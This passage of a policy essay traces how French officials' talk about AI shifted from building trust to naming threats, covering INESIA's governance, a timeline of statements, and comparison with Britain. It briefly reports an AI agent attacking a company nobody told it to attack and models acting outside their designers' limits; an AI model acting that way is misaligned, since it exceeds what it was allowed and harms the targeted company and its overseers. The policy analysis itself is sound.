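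"Public" assessment is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a public body runs the tests or that everyone can read the results. INESIA's assessments are public in the first sense, but a secretariat responsible for national security will sometimes have good reasons to keep a result secret, for example if it shows exactly how a model breaks into hospital networks. Safety researchers face the same dilemma and often publish the finding without the method.

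### From trust to threat

French officials described the dangers of AI quite differently in 2024 and in 2026.

| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | AI Commission | Existential risks are hypothetical |
| May 2024 | LNE and Inria | Evaluation will help to apply European law |
| December 2024 | Guillaume Avrin | The safety institute is part of France's leadership in trustworthy AI |
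| January 2025 | Clara Chappaz | The institute will help people to use AI "in confidence" |
| April 2026 | Conseil de l'IA et du numérique | Reactions to Claude Mythos range "from panic to denial" |
| October 2026 | Jean-Noël Barrot | Models that act outside their designers' limits are a very real threat |
| November 2026 | Emmanuel Macron | AI poses "real risks to our collective security" |

In the earlier statements, the problem is mainly that people might not trust AI enough to use it. InDiplomacy (2025) quotes Chappaz saying that the institute would help the government understand models in order to build trust. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* ("Making France an AI power"), by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle (2025), also presents INESIA as a way to "create trust" and so help the French tame AI, along with education and public discussions in "AI cafés".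 Parliament had also worried about public acceptance in its 2017 report, but it recommended television programmes, while the government of 2025 proposed tests, which are a better basis for trust because a product can fail them.

The April 2026 statement falls between the two. Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) treats Anthropic's Mythos as part of the contest between attackers and defenders that has always driven cybersecurity. This view is reasonable for a criminal who uses Mythos, but less helpful for an agent that attacks a company nobody told it to attack, which happened three months later.

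The state therefore now accepts one of the safety community's central claims, that a capable model can do serious harm its makers didn't intend. It did so after incidents ministers could name, though the arguments had been available in French for years. None of these statements mentions extinction or superintelligence, and Macron's three priorities include neither alignment research nor slowing down. French officials have so far asked for better tests and quicker warnings once a model exists, while a safety researcher would want to know before anyone builds the next generation of models whether it can be controlled.

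Britain also gave more prominence to crime and national security when it renamed its own institute, three days after the Paris summit. However, it kept its alignment and loss-of-control researchers, many of whom came from the safety community. Those researchers are a bigger practical difference between the two countries than the names of their institutes. INESIA draws most of its staff from cybersecurity, product testing and the regulation of online platforms, who will naturally look first for the failures they know.

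INESIA is supervised by both a security secretariat and an economy ministry, which could also cause trouble if a French company trains a dangerous model. The state is a customer of Mistral and has spent three years promoting it. If INESIA's tests showed that a new Mistral model could break into company networks, the secretariat would have a strong reason to delay the release, while the ministry would have an equally strong one to hope the tests were wrong.
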